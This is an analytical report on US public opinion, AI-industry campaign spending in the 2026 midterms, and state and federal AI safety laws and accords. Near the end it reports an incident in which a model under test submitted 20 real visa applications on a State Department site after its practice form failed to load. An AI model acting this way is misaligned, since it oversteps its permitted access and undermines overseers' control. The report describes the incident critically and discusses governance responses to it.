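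Accelerationists have few voters behind them. In the AP-NORC poll, 8 per cent of people thought AI was developing too slowly, as did 2 per cent in Pew's. Accelerationists would have more support if they also won over people who think the pace is about right, who made up 27 per cent in October.

### Trust follows the party in power

In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the share had fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans and risen to 74 per cent among Democrats. Gottfried and colleagues also found that a gap had opened over whether American companies would develop AI responsibly. Supporters of the two parties had been almost equally doubtful, but now 65 per cent of Democrats doubted it, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans.

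The Rutgers researchers found a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. People's trust in AI probably depends partly on what they think of those in charge of it, and several technology leaders had become visible supporters of Trump.

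Republicans are also divided among themselves. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in March, which Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported, 33 per cent of Republicans felt positive about AI and 33 per cent negative, compared with 20 and 56 per cent of Democrats. Steve Bannon attacks the AI industry in the name of Trump's MAGA movement, but 57 per cent of Republicans who identify with the movement had a favourable view of AI in April, compared with 53 per cent of all Republicans, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. However, Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest fall in any political group.

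Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the NBC poll, 20 per cent said the Republicans handle it better, 19 per cent said the Democrats do, and a third said neither was doing a good job. Fox got a very different result, with 51 per cent choosing the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, apparently because almost everyone had to pick one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. More people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24 per cent) than on any other area.

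Voters care less about the rivalry with China than policymakers in Washington do. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China extremely or very important for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. But respondents could call both aims important, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose. Pollsters could test this by asking all respondents about the same safety rule, after telling a random half that China has no such rule. Much lower support in that half would show that concern about falling behind China strongly affects voters' views on safety rules.

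### Which dangers do people have in mind?

Many of the eight in ten people who want the government to keep AI under human control may be thinking of everyday decisions rather than an AI takeover. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a job application, a loan or a prisoner's parole.

Jobs are a more common worry. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, and 70 per cent expected job losses in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. People can have both fears. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing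 his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*.

Opposition to data centres is largely separate from concern about catastrophic AI risk. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Safety advocates therefore cannot assume that everyone who opposes a data centre supports slowing AI down.

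Polls also differ on how much AI matters when people vote. In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points to an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent named them as the most important issue. These results are compatible, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so the 56 per cent includes people concerned only about data centres' effect on their electricity bills.

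### What divides the right

Technology investors and populists both belong to Trump's coalition. Investors such as Marc Andreessen trust markets more than officials, so they want a single federal law that regulates AI lightly. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley see the largest AI companies as powers that can dominate workers and families, not as ordinary market competitors, and are willing to use the state against these companies.

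The investors and the populists also mean different things by putting America first. The investors want American companies to beat Chinese ones, while the populists put American workers and children first and think an American company can harm them as easily as a foreign one. The two groups also disagree about whether AI should alter or replace humans. Some accelerationists would welcome a successor to humanity, while Hawley opposes even using AI to enhance people.

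Vice-President J. D. Vance has shown sympathy for both groups. As a senator in 2024, he accused big technology companies of regulatory capture, as accelerationists do. He also praised Lina Khan, the Biden official best known for suing those companies.

Republican governors have their own reasons for caution, since voters blame them for high electricity bills. One Trump adviser told Fortune (2025) that governors were the most worried about a backlash among leading Republicans. The adviser said the party wanted to "win the AI race" but had not worked out what that meant. But Mike DeWine of Ohio had intervened to preserve a tax exemption for data centres and did not expect local opposition to hold them back much.

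Libertarians want to limit government, but they reach different conclusions about local and state decisions on AI. The Cato Institute thinks data centres have economic benefits, yet says local communities should be free to refuse them. It objects to state laws on AI safety because a law passed in California or New York can bind developers across the country. A governor who believes in states' rights could reach the opposite conclusion about these laws.

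### What divides the left

Bernie Sanders believes that an unregulated market will give most of the gains from AI to its owners. After local voters rejected data centres in November, he called for a national ban on building them. In late October, a group of House progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout if an AI bubble bursts, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

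Pro-industry Democrats think growth will help poorer people if it reaches the places where they live. Jesse Jackson Jr., who ran for Congress in Illinois, said he wanted his economically marginalised district to take part in the AI revolution from the start. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* lists him among the three largest beneficiaries of the industry's main super PAC at the time, alongside two other Democrats: Melissa Bean, a former investment banker, and Ritchie Torres, a centrist congressman from the Bronx. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

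Other Democrats would let private companies build advanced AI under binding rules. They include Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who all helped write state AI laws. All three had support from a network that Anthropic funds, so people who distrust every AI company are suspicious of them. Gage reports that these critics want Democrats to treat the industry's money as toxic.

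Some Democrats combine warnings about extinction with criticism of billionaires. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. A voter could applaud this because they fear extinction or because they dislike billionaires.

People who disagree on other issues often agree about AI. Left-wing and right-wing populists both fight data centres, and in 2025, 17 Republican governors joined Democratic officials in opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws. These alliances tend to cover only one issue. A conservative who votes against a data centre may still reject a treaty to slow AI, since about six in ten Republicans in the Fox poll wanted the United States to act independently.

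### The campaign networks

Four groups did much of the AI-related campaigning in the midterms. The results below come from Gage and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

| Group | Who is behind it | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law with light regulation, overriding state laws | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
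| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | Make the industry's money politically toxic | All five targets lost in November |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, formerly of the Harris campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six targets lost |

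Leading the Future started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz have given $25 million each, and the Brockmans have given $25 million together. Leading the Future passes money to a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network as modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent about $200 million in 2024, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

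The network learned from Fairshake to talk about what voters already care about. Its advertisements discuss economic opportunity or immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A victory for one of its candidates is therefore weak evidence about whether voters want lighter AI rules. Meta concentrated on state elections and put $65 million into two groups of its own.

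Public First also has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its founders reasoned that rules for frontier AI will last only if both parties support them. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February and had given $40 million by the election. These donations invite the charge of regulatory capture, although the rules would bind Anthropic as well.

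### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, in which Alex Bores came second. Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the software company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

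Leading the Future could claim to have defeated its chief target, Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, so its attacks may have made him better known. His defeat also shows the limits of Public First's money, since his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents.

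The victory provoked a backlash against Leading the Future. Public First said a week later that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named donors, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

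### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the AI groups' spending range from tens of millions of dollars to well over $100 million, but the largest are claims about fundraising. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, which includes money raised by affiliated non-profits, according to NOTUS (2026). By April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings show only about $81 million for its super PACs, because the non-profit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

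The lead committee passed money to its two arms, which then bought the advertisements. This is why Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed it with no independent expenditures (money a group spends for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement) in June, although it had spent $24.4 million by the end of March. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports another $20 million of transfers to the arms in the second quarter. Adding the transfers to the arms' own spending counts the same dollars twice.

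| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | All spending by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| $37.3 million | Its independent expenditures in 50 races | Citation Needed |
| $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by pro-industry groups up to 6 November | Gage |
| More than $63 million | Spending by Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by safety and populist groups up to 6 November | Gage |

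The first two figures are consistent. Leading the Future's super PACs raised about $81 million and had just over $20 million left, so they spent about $60 million, including on staff and consultants. The $37.3 million also matches press reports of $27.4 million for the primaries (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*) and about $10 million for the general election (Stan).

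Gage's lower figure is harder to explain. Her source also uses federal filings, and late reports account for some of the difference. On 6 November the record showed $3.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina. Citation Needed now shows $5.2 million, of which Transformer attributes $2.5 million to Building the Future, an arm the network created late in the campaign. That race accounts for $2 million of the $9.4 million gap between the two totals.

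Gage's figures for both camps add up to $72.3 million, while Stan gives $79 million for 68 House and Senate seats. The trackers include somewhat different groups. Both totals were small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election.

### A Democratic year

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took both chambers of Congress. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most disapproved of Trump's tariffs and of military action against Iran. These voters had reasons to reject Republicans whatever they thought of AI.

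Candidates supported by the two AI networks mostly won or lost along party lines. Gage names nine whom Public First, the safety network, supported in the general election and four whom Leading the Future, the industry network, supported. All five Democrats among them won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First had the better record, with five winners to Leading the Future's one, but this is weak evidence that its support was more effective, because party alone predicts all but one of the results. In one Florida district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First.

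The populist groups' perfect record has the same weakness. They claim 11 wins from 11 targets, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten different targets. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A wave in favour of Democrats can't explain his loss, but one race isn't enough to rule out other causes, such as dislike of incumbents.

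### What did the money achieve?

Leading the Future's record of 41 winners from 48 candidates is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates were running in seats that their party almost always holds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of them each had a 98 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 would then be expected to win even if the network spent nothing.

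The network often chose candidates who were already ahead. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes its support for Trump-endorsed front-runners in Louisiana and Oklahoma. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS. Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage lists, including Graham's. Aaron Flint also lost in November, in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called reliably Republican in the spring.

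Money may have mattered more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and many candidates are little known. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries and only Jackson had lost. But here too the network may have picked likely winners. Researchers would learn more by comparing similar candidates with and without its support, or by showing an advertisement in randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

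Donors may also have aims that election results don't show. A safe incumbent who is grateful for help will sit in Congress for years. The network needs only enough allies there to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the network had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI rules at all. If that worked, some bills would never have been introduced, an effect that spending trackers don't record.

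Politicians backed by Leading the Future don't always share its donors' views on AI regulation. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was another major beneficiary of its spending, wants federal guardrails and says that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

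### Voting on data centres

Local ballot measures provide cleaner evidence of what voters want, because no candidate's party appears beside the question. On election day, voters in ten states went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to rules about permits and zoning. Opponents may also have concentrated on places where they expected to win.

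Opposition to data centres in Annenberg's polls rose from 49 per cent early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Politicians followed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study that found candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, endorsed an audit of data-centre development. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new restrictions after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to technology firms.

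Trump, by contrast, said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should refuse a data centre. The researchers in The Conversation think this hurt his party. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican, and opposition was still linked to voting plans after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and other traits. But people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

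A town that rejects a data centre may do little to slow AI, because the company can build elsewhere. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

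## How have these positions changed law and government policy?

By December 2026, California and New York had laws on catastrophic AI risk, but Congress had passed none. Accelerationists and people who feared losing to China had blocked or weakened several proposals, but had failed to get Congress to override the states. Safety advocates had won legal requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents in some states, but little more than promises at the federal level.

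### California tries twice

In 2024 Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, the first major American bill aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them for violations.

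Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules on national security should come from the federal government, and the campaign that Andreessen's firm funded warned that China would take the lead.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although a small one could be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. This is close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want rules to depend on how people use AI. His objection is fair for dangers such as a bad decision in a hospital, but weak for loss of control, which people mostly fear from the largest models. Politics also mattered, since Nancy Pelosi and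 other Californian Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, and most of the companies it covered were in the state. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the same time, so he was not against regulation in general.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended starting with transparency, and in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than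 $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below the 100 million deaths in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, so the law could produce warnings long before a catastrophe on that scale.

Under SB 53, a company with a weak safety plan complies as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. The law does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require companies to hire an auditor. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Supporters can answer that a published plan gives employees, journalists and investors commitments to hold the company to. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which mostly required what the company said it was already doing.

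### From Paris to the Action Plan

In February 2025 Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Abiri quotes him, and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. He also said that officials should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules. This combined the race argument with the charge of regulatory capture. The two arguments are consistent only if start-ups, rather than established companies, keep America ahead.

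The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on AI, which China signed.

Vance was defending a decision Trump had made on his first day back in office, when he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Rivalry with China was therefore only part of the reason, and a Republican president would probably have revoked the order even without that rivalry.

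The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, presented winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, none of which dealt with catastrophic risk. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, one sped up the building of data centres, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third required agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models.

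The plan was less hostile to safety than Vance's speech. It called for tests of frontier models for national security risks, research on interpretability, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The House Science Committee (2026) notes in a hearing paper that the plan matches many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier bipartisan report, including better evaluations of AI. Officials who believed in the race could accept tests because tests also help to build better weapons and catch foreign spies, but they objected to rules that let someone stop a model's release.

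### The attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

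The vote was a heavy defeat for the race argument, though less heavy than the margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Blackburn wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Republican governors didn't want to lose their powers. Few of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium did so because of catastrophic risk, but the result left states free to legislate on it.

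Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out at the time, but he can sue to block it or withhold grants from states that keep it.

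On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also asked for comments on a statement that its rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers each of these moves, none of which had produced a federal law by the end of November.

The threats may still have worked in Colorado, whose 2024 act was meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. But Polis had doubts about the act from the start, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. The case also shows how broad preemption can be, since the act had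 nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The industry has a reasonable complaint about inconsistent laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate on 1 December that some states make websites verify users' ages while others limit the personal data needed to do it. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), more than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Small businesses may struggle with 50 sets of rules on chatbots, but neither point is about the most powerful models,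 such as those trained with 10^26 calculations, which small businesses don't train.

### States that went ahead

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act a few days after Trump's order. The legislature had passed a stronger version in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Hochul agreed to sign only after the legislature accepted a text much closer to California's law. The new text dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The industry had lobbied hard for these changes. But copying California also weakened the complaint about inconsistent state laws, because a company that complies in one state already meets most of the other's requirements. The act takes effect in January 2027.

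Republicans in Utah have had the same dispute. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with an added duty to protect children who use chatbots. It passed a House committee with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring the bill back. His victory suggests that Republican voters didn't punish him for defying Trump on AI, though local issues could explain much of the result.

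| Measure | What frontier developers must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Write a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor, be able to shut models down, hold back models with an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
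| HB 286, Utah | Publish plans for safety and child protection, report incidents within 15 days | Died in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Submit to audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders | Pending |

Legislators who want audits also have to decide who should do them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. The scheme would have drawn on expertise that the state lacks and given companies a reason to submit to inspection. But the certifiers would have depended on developers for business. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds that their clients wanted to sell.

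Illinois considered its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. Each state that acts makes a single federal law more attractive to companies, and some may accept stricter federal duties to get one.

### What Congress has on the table

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to strike that bargain in a June 2026 draft that combined federal rules with a three-year freeze on some state laws. A safety group said the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who then wrote to oppose the freeze.

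On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

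In November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed turning the bill's ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state rules would survive instead of being replaced by federal ones. If the federal law required companies to report an incident within three days, for example, a state could still require it within one. But it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. If a state demands faster reports but no audits, a court might have to decide whether its law protects people more than the federal one.

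A floor would remove most of what the industry hoped to gain from preemption, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the start of December. Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would also make companies disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits, which is part of what Amodei wants.

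Other bills go much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would threaten some AI company employees with criminal penalties. Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy prefer liability and would let victims sue when AI agents hack them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) collects these proposals.

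The Sanders bill shows how hard it is to write a ban on superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. Models already did both in 2026, though nobody would call them far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The ban might cover products already on sale if a model had to meet only some of the criteria, but if it had to meet all of them, developers could argue for years about whether a model met the last one.

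All of these bills will be hard to pass. The Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and they would need 67 to override a Trump veto. They also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Some members of both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress. The Cato Institute expects federal debate to stall and the states to do more, which it regrets.

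### The White House changes course, partly

In June 2026 Trump brought back a form of the government review that he had abolished 17 months earlier. The signed order offers a 30-day review of powerful new models before release. A draft from May had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and David Sacks, PPC Land reports. Officials and companies worried about the effect on innovation, according to EY. The shorter review might find a dangerous ability but leave too little time for the kind of full investigation that METR wants.

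Several developers had already accepted the principle in May, when they agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, early access to their models. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos model to selected partners, and it called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic was thus presenting a safety review as part of the AI race. OpenAI and Google also welcomed the order.

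In September, after Amodei had asked for a slowdown, Trump said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His answer is weak because even a very smart president could act on a danger only if someone told him about it, and OpenAI itself had been slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

Two weeks later he invited the industry's leaders to the White House and signed an agreement on safety with six of them.

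### What the Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long and, despite its name, applies to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The main concerns are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must make sure its models don't hack other systems.
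2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD also met Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

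On paper, the Accord is stricter than California's SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a board committee. But Congress did not pass the Accord, so breaking it is not an offence, and no agency has the power to inspect companies or fine them for failing to comply. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no standard way of testing. Each company therefore chooses who examines it and decides what counts as a "robust" control. The auditors report to the company's own board, and companies can also leave the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

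There may be one indirect way to punish a broken promise. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over false statements. Anthropic could be in legal trouble if it falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not if it hired no auditor and said nothing about it.

On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

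Promises like these can still become law. In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and in 2024 a larger group promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety plans. SB 53 made much the same promise a legal duty. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the Accord as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But companies can also drop their promises, as Anthropic did once its promise to pause became a burden.

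The Accord also leaves out what Amodei had asked for most urgently. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and it provides for visiting auditors rather than evaluators who have a desk and a laptop at the company. Trump could sign it without contradicting anything he had said about winning.

### Clayton's task force and the visa forms

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do.

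The members include Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. One of the three vice-chairs, Scott Kupor, used to be a partner in Andreessen's firm, and Sacks takes part from outside. So people who doubt the case for regulation are well represented. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Trahan's complaint that the body lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The criticism is fair, since the next president could abolish the body with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order.

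The task force's first subject was an incident that began when Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October.

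The task force responded within days, saying that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

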